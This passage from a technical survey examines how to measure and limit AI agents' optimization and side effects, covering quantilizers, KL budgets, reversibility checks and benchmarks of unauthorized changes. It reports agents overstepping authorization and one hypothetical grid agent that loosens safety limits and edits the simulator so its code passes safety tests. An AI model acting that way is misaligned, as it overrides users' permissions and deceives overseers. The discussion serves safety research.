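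Scores are much lower if the baseline already has the tools. In the earlier example, the deletion scored ten bits against random valid commands. If the harness instead offers eight buttons, one of which frees 400 gigabytes, a random press hits that one one time in eight, so pressing it scores three bits. A developer can therefore cut the score from 166 bits to three by turning a command into a button, even though the disk ends up the same.

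### Who gets the credit for a tool

In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. One reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. For example, you can buy a phone that smart engineers designed. Yudkowsky replied that a number of bits in one domain isn't the same as intelligence.

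Armstrong accepts that the measure mixes ability with resources. An idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and a naive search running across the whole internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, a codebreaking computer from the Second World War. He doesn't consider this a drawback, because the measure is meant for a whole system in its real situation.

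Like a king, a language-model agent with an administrator's password can bring about improbable outcomes with little effort. If a company wants to know what the agent could do to its systems, it should test the agent with the password. But if the company is choosing between two models, it should give both the same access, because otherwise the results will mostly reflect the difference in access.

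We could try to divide the bits between the agent and its tools. Suppose the company installs a program that finds and removes every duplicate file in a single call. The table gives made-up probabilities of freeing at least as much space as that call does.

| Who gives the commands | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| A random choice of valid commands | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 16 |
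| The agent | 1 in 4 | Certain |

The agent and the program together add 20 bits over random commands without the program. If we add the program first, it accounts for 16 of those bits, and the agent adds the other four by choosing the right call. If we add the agent first, it accounts for 18 bits, and the program adds two. The formula doesn't specify which order to use.

Adding the program first seems better when many agents share it. If 1,000 agents make the same call on 1,000 similar disks, a baseline without the program gives them 20,000 bits in total, 16,000 of which come from work the programmers did once. Deep Blue raises the same problem, because its programmers optimized once while the program had to optimize in every game.

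Yudkowsky lets us credit the tool itself. We can call a Toyota Corolla optimized, even if we hardly value it for its own sake, because it is unusually useful for reaching other goals. By that standard, the 16 bits measure how useful the duplicate remover is to someone who picks commands at random. Its usefulness to the agent would be only two bits, because the agent could often have succeeded without it.

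### Every long path is improbable

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, and the baseline picks one of eight possible calls at random each time. There are 8⁵⁰ = 2¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, so each has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, whether it rescues the disk or lists the same folder 50 times. If we scored the sequence itself, every run of 50 calls would get 150 bits and every run of 100 calls would get 300, so the score would only measure the number of calls.

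To score the outcome, we have to add up the probabilities of all sequences that lead to a result at least as good. The total depends on what the result requires.

| What has to happen in 50 random calls | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One exact sequence of 50 calls | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ | 150 |
| Three particular calls, in order, at the very start | 1 in 512 | 9 |
| The same three calls in a row at any point | About 1 in 11 | 3.5 |
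| One particular call at any point | 99.9% | 0.002 |

If a single call at any point in the run is enough to free the disk, almost every random run succeeds. The agent then scores close to zero, however elaborate its other 49 calls were.

Treating sequences with the same final state as one outcome is a form of coarse-graining. We can also group actions by meaning. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent would have done in a different situation, given what it did in this one. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it.

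A token-level method makes "2" more likely in the second scene because the agent wrote "2" in the first, so it predicts that a cautious agent will be reckless. Pona and colleagues first classify the choice as cautious or courageous, then make the cautious options more likely in the new scene. They warn that using too few groups hides important differences and using too many makes the results hard to interpret. For the disk agent, a "deletes files" group would be too coarse because it would include both deleting duplicates and deleting backups.

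### Counting by step or by run

Another option is to score each step and add the scores. Suppose that under the baseline, each of 20 steps is equally likely to free 10 gigabytes or fill 10. The agent frees space in 15 steps and fills it in five, a net gain of 100 gigabytes. Each step that frees space scores one bit and the others score zero, for a total of 15 bits. But about one random run in 48 gains at least 100 gigabytes, so the agent's run as a whole scores only 5.6 bits.

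The sum is higher because good steps raise it and bad steps never lower it, so even an agent that chose at random would score ten bits on average.

Scoring by step also requires ranking single steps, which is hard when a step's value depends on what comes later. A careful agent might copy the backups to a second folder on the same disk, check the copy, move it to cheaper storage and then delete the originals. The first step uses 400 gigabytes, so it ranks near the bottom if we judge it by free space. Scoring the whole run avoids this problem, but an investigator can't tell from that score which step mattered.

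### When to measure the outcome

To score a whole run, we have to decide when it ends. Suppose a nightly program recreates the missing backup folder, and employees do a big clean-up at the end of each month. The table uses invented probabilities for how much space the company would have gained by each time without the agent. We assume that no outcome is worse than gaining nothing.

| Time of measurement | Deletion | Sorting |
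|---|---|---|
| After one minute | 16 bits | 0 bits |
| After one hour | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| The next morning | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The end of the month | 0 bits | 0.1 bits |

The scores depend on when the outcome is measured. After a minute, the deletion scores higher because it has freed 400 gigabytes, which is very unlikely to happen so quickly without the agent, while the sorting has freed nothing. By the next morning, new backups have filled the space again, so the sorting scores higher. As explained in an earlier section, the sorting can't outscore the deletion on any baseline when the gains are 40 and 400 gigabytes, but by morning the deletion's gain is zero. By the end of the month, the company would almost certainly have freed 40 gigabytes anyway, so the sorting scores close to zero.

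The best time to measure depends on the agent's intended goal. If an employee needs space for an upload that evening, we should measure free space that evening. If the company wants the disk to stay usable, we could rank outcomes by the average free space over a month. Both scores would be valid, but they measure success at different goals, so anyone who reports a score in bits for a long-running agent should also report when they measured and why.

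### Effects far from the agent

A command that changes files can go on to affect employees and then customers. *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that agents are interesting because they optimize things far from themselves. A rock leaves the room around it much the same, even if we could say that it "wants" to do whatever it does. "Far" here means separated by many intermediate layers of cause and effect, such as the states of the world at each moment between planning a party and holding it.

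Wentworth uses an earlier theorem that distant parts of a system affect each other only through a summary, usually a small one, of the information that survives each layer between them. This summary is then a natural way to define the agent's actions. It leaves out the air molecules that bump into a person's hair, and it stays the same if we count a driver and a car as one agent.

This helps with language-model agents, because it usually won't matter whether we count the harness as part of the agent. But to determine who gets the credit for a tool, we still have to decide whether the world without the agent contains it.

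Wentworth also proved that the number of bits of optimization can only fall with distance. Bits here means the KL divergence between what happens with the agent and what happens under a reference. For example, if a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and tilting the box leaves it equally likely to be in any of four, that is two bits. The result applies the data-processing inequality to one layer after another. For a layer A and the next layer B, we can split the divergence of the pair in two ways:

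KL(A and B) = KL(A) + average KL(B given A) = KL(A) + 0

KL(A and B) = KL(B) + average KL(A given B) ≥ KL(B)

The zero comes from assuming that B responds to A the same way with and without the agent. The second line holds because a KL divergence is never negative, so KL(B) can't exceed KL(A).

Suppose an agent sends one bit by choosing a yes-or-no instruction that would otherwise be random. If the first person to pass on the instruction gets it wrong one time in ten, 0.53 bits remain, and a second, equally unreliable person reduces this to 0.32 bits. Similar mathematics leads to a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

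Wentworth compares an agent to a phased array, in which many small antennas send out waves that add up to one strong beam. Likewise, a long run of small commands can add up to a large effect on something distant. The theorem allows this because it limits the distant effect by the bits in all the commands together.

In practice, the limit is very loose. One reader imagined an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. In an hour, a player can apply at most 36 million bits, so the limit only rules out reliably causing results whose probability is below 2^(−36,000,000) when the inputs are random. Another reader pointed out that a game doesn't receive random inputs when nobody is playing. If the reference is an idle player, any key press has a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, and there is no limit. The same is true of a language-model agent if we compare it with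 one that sends no commands.

The theorem also doesn't limit how large an effect is, so ten tokens can still delete a company's backups. A commenter imagined sending a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. By this measure, that is fairly little optimization, because random typing isn't so unlikely to produce a few lines. Wentworth agreed, but added that the sender would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims for. So the bits limit how precisely an agent can choose among distant results.

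An agent that reads before it acts can do much more with the same commands. Wentworth conjectured that observing *n* bits lets a system perform at most *n* more bits of optimization. Here, "bits of optimization" has a different meaning, which is how much we could learn about the system's goal by looking at the outcome.

A password-protected channel is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the channel carries a million bits, but only if the sender first enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who has seen the password gets the full million through. Companies protect their systems this way, though some readers thought the example artificial. An agent that finds an access key in a file may therefore gain far more than the length of the key suggests.

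### Lists of permitted changes

People who evaluate agents mostly avoid these problems by not using a probability baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized. A program replays the agent's calls, checks whether the agent completed the task, and flags every successful change that isn't on the list.

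Eleven models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They completed 89.2% of the tasks but made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of the runs. The rate of unauthorized changes depended heavily on the kind of trap in the task.

| Trap | Example of an unauthorized change | Runs with unauthorized changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forwarding one of two emails with the same subject instead of asking which | 38.8% |
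| Overreach | Answering a customer's email and also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Moving a meeting and sending outside partners new invitations that nobody requested | 6.5% |

The ambiguous tasks use a stricter standard because their list of allowed changes is empty. Any change counts against the agent, even if it guessed correctly. The system prompt told the models to ask when a request was ambiguous, so the 38.8% rate does reflect failures to follow instructions, but it isn't directly comparable to the other three rates. Without the ambiguous tasks, the overall rate was 8.4%.

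The rate of unauthorized changes was also higher when the target was connected to other records. It was about 22% when the target belonged to a series or thread and 21% when related records were spread over several tools, compared with 9% for isolated targets. Among the models, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same number of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes three times as often. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the rates may be out of date.

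The list is a kind of baseline, but it can't produce a score in bits because it assigns no probabilities. It only determines whether the agent had permission for a change. If the list allowed only the removal of duplicates, the program would accept the disk agent's hour of sorting and flag the deletion, as the company would want. The time of measurement also matters less, because the program checks each change when it happens.

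The disadvantage of a list is that it doesn't measure how large each violation is. An unnecessary comment on a ticket and a cancelled series of meetings each count as one violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that it measures whether agents comply with their authorization, not how much harm they do.

Someone also has to write the list, and users often don't know everything a task requires. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that came up later from the project.

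For example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. A list based only on the user's words might forbid the extra changes needed to prevent this. Liu and colleagues therefore check the finished work against fixed requirements that the user never fully states. The eight frontier models they tested succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with a partial instruction than with a complete one.

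This benchmark penalizes agents for doing only what the user asked, while SABENCH penalizes them for doing more. Neither counts reading as a violation, so an agent could do well on both by investigating freely and asking before it changes anything outside the request.

### Replaying a run with one thing changed

We could also compare a run with how the same run would have gone under a different instruction. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) does this for an agent that configures a 5G network. Rerunning the agent with the new instruction would mix the instruction's effect with chance, since the model picks its tokens partly at random and network traffic varies.

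Their method keeps the randomness fixed when the instruction changes. To pick a token, the system adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the token with the highest total. If we save those numbers, we can replay the choice under a different instruction. We can't save the network's random events this way, so a neural network estimates which events would explain what happened, and a simulator replays them.

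In 100 test cases, the average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the agent and the network from scratch. For delays, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. The "real" network was a detailed simulation, which made it possible to check the predictions.

The replay uses tokens, so it could run into the problem with the bear and the lion if the new instruction changed what the agent's words meant. This matters less for network settings, which have fixed names. The need for a simulator is a larger obstacle for general-purpose agents. A company can copy its disk and replay a clean-up, but it can't find out this way how its customers would have reacted to a different email.

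*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids the simulation by using a comparison agreed in advance. It treats agents' actions as risks to underwrite. An action has side effects if, compared with a null action named in the contract, it changes the probabilities for designated parts of the outside world, such as databases or legal commitments, and the agent can't quickly and cheaply reverse the change. The operator can't pick the null action after seeing the price, so it can't choose whichever baseline makes the agent look harmless.

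This works like a stepwise inaction baseline, so it has the same problem when doing nothing is dangerous. But a contract at least makes the choice explicit, so the two sides can argue about it before anything goes wrong.

### Whether a tool call can be undone

Several groups consider only whether a tool call can be reversed, which requires no probabilities for outcomes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label each tool as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive, although it only adds a message to a mailbox, because the recipients may already have read it. A program then replays each run and checks whether the agent asked before every destructive call, avoided repeating actions such as payments, and read the current data before changing it.

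Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools on 20 servers into five reversibility classes. They put 62% of the tools in the safest class and 21% in the least reversible one. In their account, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of it, the agent or user has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

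Even then, returning to the earlier state may be the wrong goal. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits someone else had made after the agent's. Removing a database table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it did before, but could destroy a row someone had since added. This is a practical version of the problem with the starting-state baseline, under which everyone's later changes count as something to reverse. Merging the two sets of changes worked when they affected separate paragraphs, and the program left overlapping edits for later.

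The classes also depend on judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were higher. No tool had an independent second rating, so the percentages are preliminary.

A call's class can depend on what happened earlier in the run. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call that could send data outside as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained successful attacks. The rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to an action, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. All 11 additional attacks were covered because the stricter rule treated web requests as a possible way to leak data. Over 1,209 ordinary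 runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

Other systems grade reversibility or use it to choose how to run a call. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a partial remedy loses points for whatever it can't restore, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. In *CASEL* (2026), a call's reversibility class determines whether the agent can try it in a sandbox first or ask a person to approve it. A separate risk estimate determines whether the agent may run the call directly.

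Reversibility matters more as runs get longer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers a user who changes a request partway through. Undoing a call takes no work if the call changed nothing, and may be impossible if its effects have no remedy. If 90% of the actions in a task are freely reversible, a run of 50 steps should contain at least five that aren't, on average. According to the paper, a better model can't reduce the work of undoing actions, but better tools can, for example by offering a way to cancel an order.

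All of these checks would block deleting the backups, or at least require confirmation, if nobody had another copy. But they would treat deleting a worthless, irreplaceable log file the same way, because reversibility doesn't measure importance.

### Impact penalties on language-model agents

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of relative reachability, or of the original attainable-utility penalty, on language-model agents that use tools. The closest is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but change what goes into it:

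penalty = sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of the baseline action|

In the original, each score is the most reward the agent could still earn for an auxiliary goal. Here, smaller language models score the action. The agent picks the action whose utility is highest after subtracting a weighted penalty. The weight goes up after a violation and down after a safe step.

Overman and Bayati tried this in text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These are the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

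| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations and lost no reward. At the 5% target, it earned only a little more than the 35.0 earned by an agent that always took the baseline action. In a separate experiment with a coding agent, the rate of bad results also stayed close to the targets.

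These results support the method for adjusting the weight, but they give little evidence about whether attainable utility works for language-model agents. The overseers judged ethics directly, whereas Turner's gridworld agents avoided side effects using random goals that contained no such information. The games also have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati replaced the inaction baseline with the available action that had the fewest ethical violations. That baseline already reflected much of what the penalty was supposed to protect.

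## Using each measure as a limit

Suppose the company keeps its disk agent but wants to limit how badly a run can go. It could cap the agent's effort or impact. It could also compare the agent with a reference policy and cap either the average difference in their behaviour or how much more likely the agent is than the reference policy to take any single action.

| Limit | What the company must know in advance | Guarantee | What still gets through |
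|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 commands | How to count commands | The run ends after 100 commands | A single destructive command |
| At most 5 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy | The reference policy's probabilities | Actions the reference policy never takes remain impossible | Harmful actions that the reference policy takes very rarely |
| No action more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy | The same probabilities, and how often the reference policy causes harm | No event becomes more than 100 times as likely | Harm that the reference policy causes fairly often |
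| An impact budget | A baseline, a deviation measure and a model of the agent's effects | Predicted impact stays within the budget | Harm that the measure ignores or the model misses |

### Caps on effort and impact

A cap on effort is easy to enforce, but it usually does little to limit results, since one command can delete a folder. Blind sampling is an exception because picking the best of 100 plans from the base model makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, so capping the number of samples also limits how much more likely any plan can become. This no longer holds if the agent learns from feedback during the search or someone trains it further.

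An impact budget is a hard limit, whereas the penalties in the gridworld experiments subtract points in proportion to impact. Suppose deleting the backups earns the agent 400 points and has an impact of 0.5, while sorting earns 40 points and has an impact of 0.1. If the penalty is β points per unit of impact, deletion scores 400 − 0.5β and sorting scores 40 − 0.1β. Deletion scores higher than sorting whenever β is below 900, and doing nothing scores higher than either when β is above 800, so no value of β makes the agent sort. A budget of 0.2 makes it sort, because deletion exceeds that budget whatever its reward.

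A penalty can work if the reward stops growing once the disk has enough space. If both runs earn 40 points, the agent sorts at any β between 0 and 400. This is one advantage of the upper limit on reward that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed.

The budget also has to cover the whole run. If it applied to each step separately, an agent could delete one small folder at a time, staying under the limit at every step, until the disk was empty.

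### Capping how much more likely anything becomes

A *quantilizer* ranks the actions a reference policy might take and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the reference policy's relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. With q = 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches an optimizer that always takes the best action the reference policy could take.

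Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would cause a crash if that made the most money, whereas a quantilizer would do so only rarely, provided that the reference policy almost never does.

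To see why, let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to one. It gives every other action a probability of zero. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) So for every action,

probability of a under the quantilizer ≤ D(a) ÷ q

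An event such as a market crash may follow from many different actions, each with some probability. If we add these up, every term is at most 1/q times as large as under the reference policy, so

probability of the event under the quantilizer ≤ probability under the reference policy ÷ q

If the reference policy causes some disaster in one run out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it in at most one run out of 10,000. This bound assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever policy chose it, but it doesn't require anyone to list the possible disasters.

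The cap also limits outcome extremity, measured against the reference policy. Results of at least 20 bits have a probability of one in 1,048,576 under that policy, so this quantilizer reaches them at most about once in 10,000 runs. It still optimizes a fair amount, since its actions average 8.1 bits by its own ranking, compared with 7.5 for the best of 100 samples, which stays within the same cap. No other policy can average more under this cap, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

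### The same disaster under a KL budget

A KL budget of 5 nats (7.2 bits) permits much worse policies than quantilizing with q = 0.01, even though the two limits are numerically close. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its reference policy.

Suppose an agent raises the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to p and otherwise keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities. Its divergence is

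p × ln(p ÷ 0.000001) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.999999)

At p = 0.41, the first term is 5.30 and the second is −0.31, so the agent is just within the budget. The disaster has become 410,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 410,000 is only 12.9, and the average multiplies that by 0.41.

| Limit | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01% |
| KL budget of 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
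| KL budget of 1 nat | 9.5% |
| KL budget of 5 nats | 41% |
| KL budget of 14 nats | 100% |

To guarantee the quantilizer's 0.01% bound with a KL budget, we would have to reduce the budget to about 0.00036 nats. That would make the agent nearly useless, since it could raise the chance of a good action only from 50% to 51.3%.

These are worst cases, which occur only if the disaster scores far higher than anything else on the agent's objective. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about the language model, the difference between the best policy within a KL limit and best-of-n sampling nearly disappears as answers get longer. But that result doesn't rule out a large difference in a single choice with one rare, highly rewarded option. For example, best-of-402 sampling has a divergence of 5 nats by the usual formula, and it picks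 the disaster at most 0.04% of the time, about a thousandth as often as the worst policy within the budget.

KL divergence is still safer to limit than some alternatives. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.05 on this distance lets an agent cause a disaster in 5% of runs even if the reference policy never would. Any finite limit on KL divergence prevents the agent from taking actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

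### How safe the reference policy has to be

The disk agent's base model deletes the backup folder in 1% of runs, and no other plan frees as much space. A quantilizer that ranks plans by free space would therefore delete the folder every time with q = 0.01, and in 10% of runs with q = 0.1.

Choosing q therefore requires an estimate of how often the reference policy causes harm, and rare harm is hard to measure. If 1,000 test runs contain no disaster, the true rate could still be about 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to 30%.

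In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) studied quantilizers that use human demonstrations as the reference policy. Carey splits an agent's true performance into the reward the designer specified and the effects the designer left out. If those effects can only be harmful, and lower performance by an average of k in the demonstrations, they lower the quantilizer's performance by at most k/q on average. For example, if employees cause an average of $2 of damage per clean-up that the specified reward doesn't count, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most $200 on average.

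The guarantee weakens if the effects left out can also be good, and disappears if there is no limit to how good they can be. Suppose that in every 1,000 clean-ups, employees destroy something worth $100,000 in one and rescue something worth as much in another. Their average effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might destroy something in 10% of runs and never rescue anything, for an average loss of $10,000.

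Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximize this leaned over and fell instead of walking. Quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizing agents in all three. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot environment, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

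These quantilizers only approximated the theoretical one because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations. For example, the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

A program can quantilize a language model's plans without any training by drawing 10,000 plans from the model and picking one at random from the best 100. A given plan a comes up 10,000 × D(a) times on average, and each copy has at most one chance in 100 of being picked. So no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under D, just as with an exact quantilizer. The drawback is having to generate and score 10,000 plans without carrying any of them out.

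### What happens over many steps

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.5, it chooses from the better half of its options, and each choice can become at most twice as likely. After 20 steps, a sequence of choices can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely, so the one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. To keep the total factor at 100 over 50 steps, the agent would need q = 0.91 at each step, which excludes only the worst 9% of its options.

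If each step does its own separate harm, then with q = 0.5 the expected harm of each step at most doubles, and so does the expected total. The greater danger is harm that depends on a combination of steps. For example, one harmless command might write part of a file, and another might run it.

Quantilizing whole runs avoids this, because q then applies to the complete sequence. But before its first step, the agent has to commit to a plan for the whole run, including how to respond to whatever it observes. For a disk clean-up of hundreds of commands, this requires a good simulation of the disk.

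KL budgets also accumulate over steps, but they add instead of multiplying. An agent that diverges by 0.1 nats at each of 50 steps has used 5 nats in total, which is enough to allow a 41% chance of the disaster. A limit per command or per token can therefore look strict but still be loose over a long run.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Developers usually have a model that learned to predict what people do, rather than a trusted policy they can sample from at will. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping an agent close to such a model doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave like the people the model predicts.

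Suppose careful administrators never delete backups, but a model trained on their work gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000 because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. By the usual standard, the model imitates them well. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the administrators. The quantilizer has the same weakness, since with q = 0.01 it could delete the backups in 10% of runs.

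Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might describe the demonstrators' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such program, another behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. The two programs fit all past observations equally well. If the second program's extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give it about a millionth of the first one's weight.

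An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching to maximizing reward. The switch adds at most about 20 bits (14 nats) of divergence, and only once, however long the agent runs. After the switch, the imitator's predictions shift toward the same behaviour. A quantilizer that used the same imitator and chose among whole policies could raise the probability of the switch by at most a factor of 1/q, to about one in 10,000 with q = 0.01.

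More training data barely helps, because it covers only some of the simple events that had never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Its total budget for a 256-token transcript was either 10 or 20 nats, and Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

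With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used most of it early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent could keep collecting that reward with almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, it established this pattern only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

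Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent's behavior had probably diverged further from human behavior than from the model's. Longer transcripts with the same total budget had less divergence per token, but the share of empty replies didn't fall, and with a budget of 20 nats it rose. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers think about total divergence.

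The experiment supports the idea that an agent can easily redirect an imitator into a simple pattern. It doesn't show that reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is also far less harmful than a catastrophe.

Cohen and colleagues ran into a problem with penalizing tokens that resembles the one with penalizing impact. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, which developers commonly use. It had no effect once the agent found a good enough strategy, and a larger penalty stopped the agent from learning anything. They then built the hard budget into the agent's design.

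Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrators are to take an action, so any agent within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrators. The same argument would repair the quantilizer's cap. But Cohen and colleagues don't know how to build a practical version, and the imitator's caution would rule out some good actions that people would never think of.

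### When the objective is slightly wrong

Limits like these would matter less if developers could give an agent the right objective. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how accurate that objective would have to be.

Cross and colleagues call an agent's objective catastrophic if pursuing it with unlimited optimizing power always drives human value to its lowest possible level. Optimizing power here is how strongly the agent concentrates probability on states it values highly. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn.

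| Trains | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about only one state in four, but it aims for that state. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass any test that allows even one state to be wrong. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so a test that rules out such objectives would have to require an error rate below about one in a million.

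The result is less severe if people rate many states as perfect, because a catastrophic objective then has to be wrong about all of them as well as the worst state. But if states vary continuously, a catastrophic objective can pass any test of this kind that allows a nonzero error rate, by agreeing with people almost everywhere and having a narrow spike of high value at the worst state.

A different test checks whether the agent cares about everything people care about, but this test can also fail. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weigh them differently than its owner does. It could then sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

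These theorems show that catastrophic objectives can pass the tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues note that the spike isn't a natural objective for a model to learn. However, Maier and colleagues argue that even if developers wrote down the perfect objective, limits on data, model size and training time would leave the trained model with a slightly different one.

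Developers might avoid the problem by describing what they want in more detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a minimum amount of information for an objective that scores only outcomes. The paper defines a catastrophe as any performance below a safety threshold set between two values. The *contemporary value* is the best average result of acting with no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. A robot that acts this way will probably just fall over. The *primordial value* is the best average result when a superintelligent robot pursues an arbitrary objective, which might lead it to rearrange the whole world.

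One of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that typed random code would be unlikely to get a change accepted.

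Their lower bound is

bits of information about people's wishes ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × KL(V†; ε)

V† is the safety threshold, and ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The KL divergence compares two weighted coins that come up heads with probabilities V† and ε. An outcome's attainability is the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and the bound uses the easiest outcome. If V† is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits, so if no outcome has an attainability above one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits.

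That would take 4 billion comparisons between pairs of outcomes, since each comparison provides at most one bit. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, much less than the text a language model learns from. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement of terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. With the same threshold, the KL term alone would reach one terabyte only if ε were about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The bound is therefore prohibitive only if an arbitrary objective almost never leads to anything people value.

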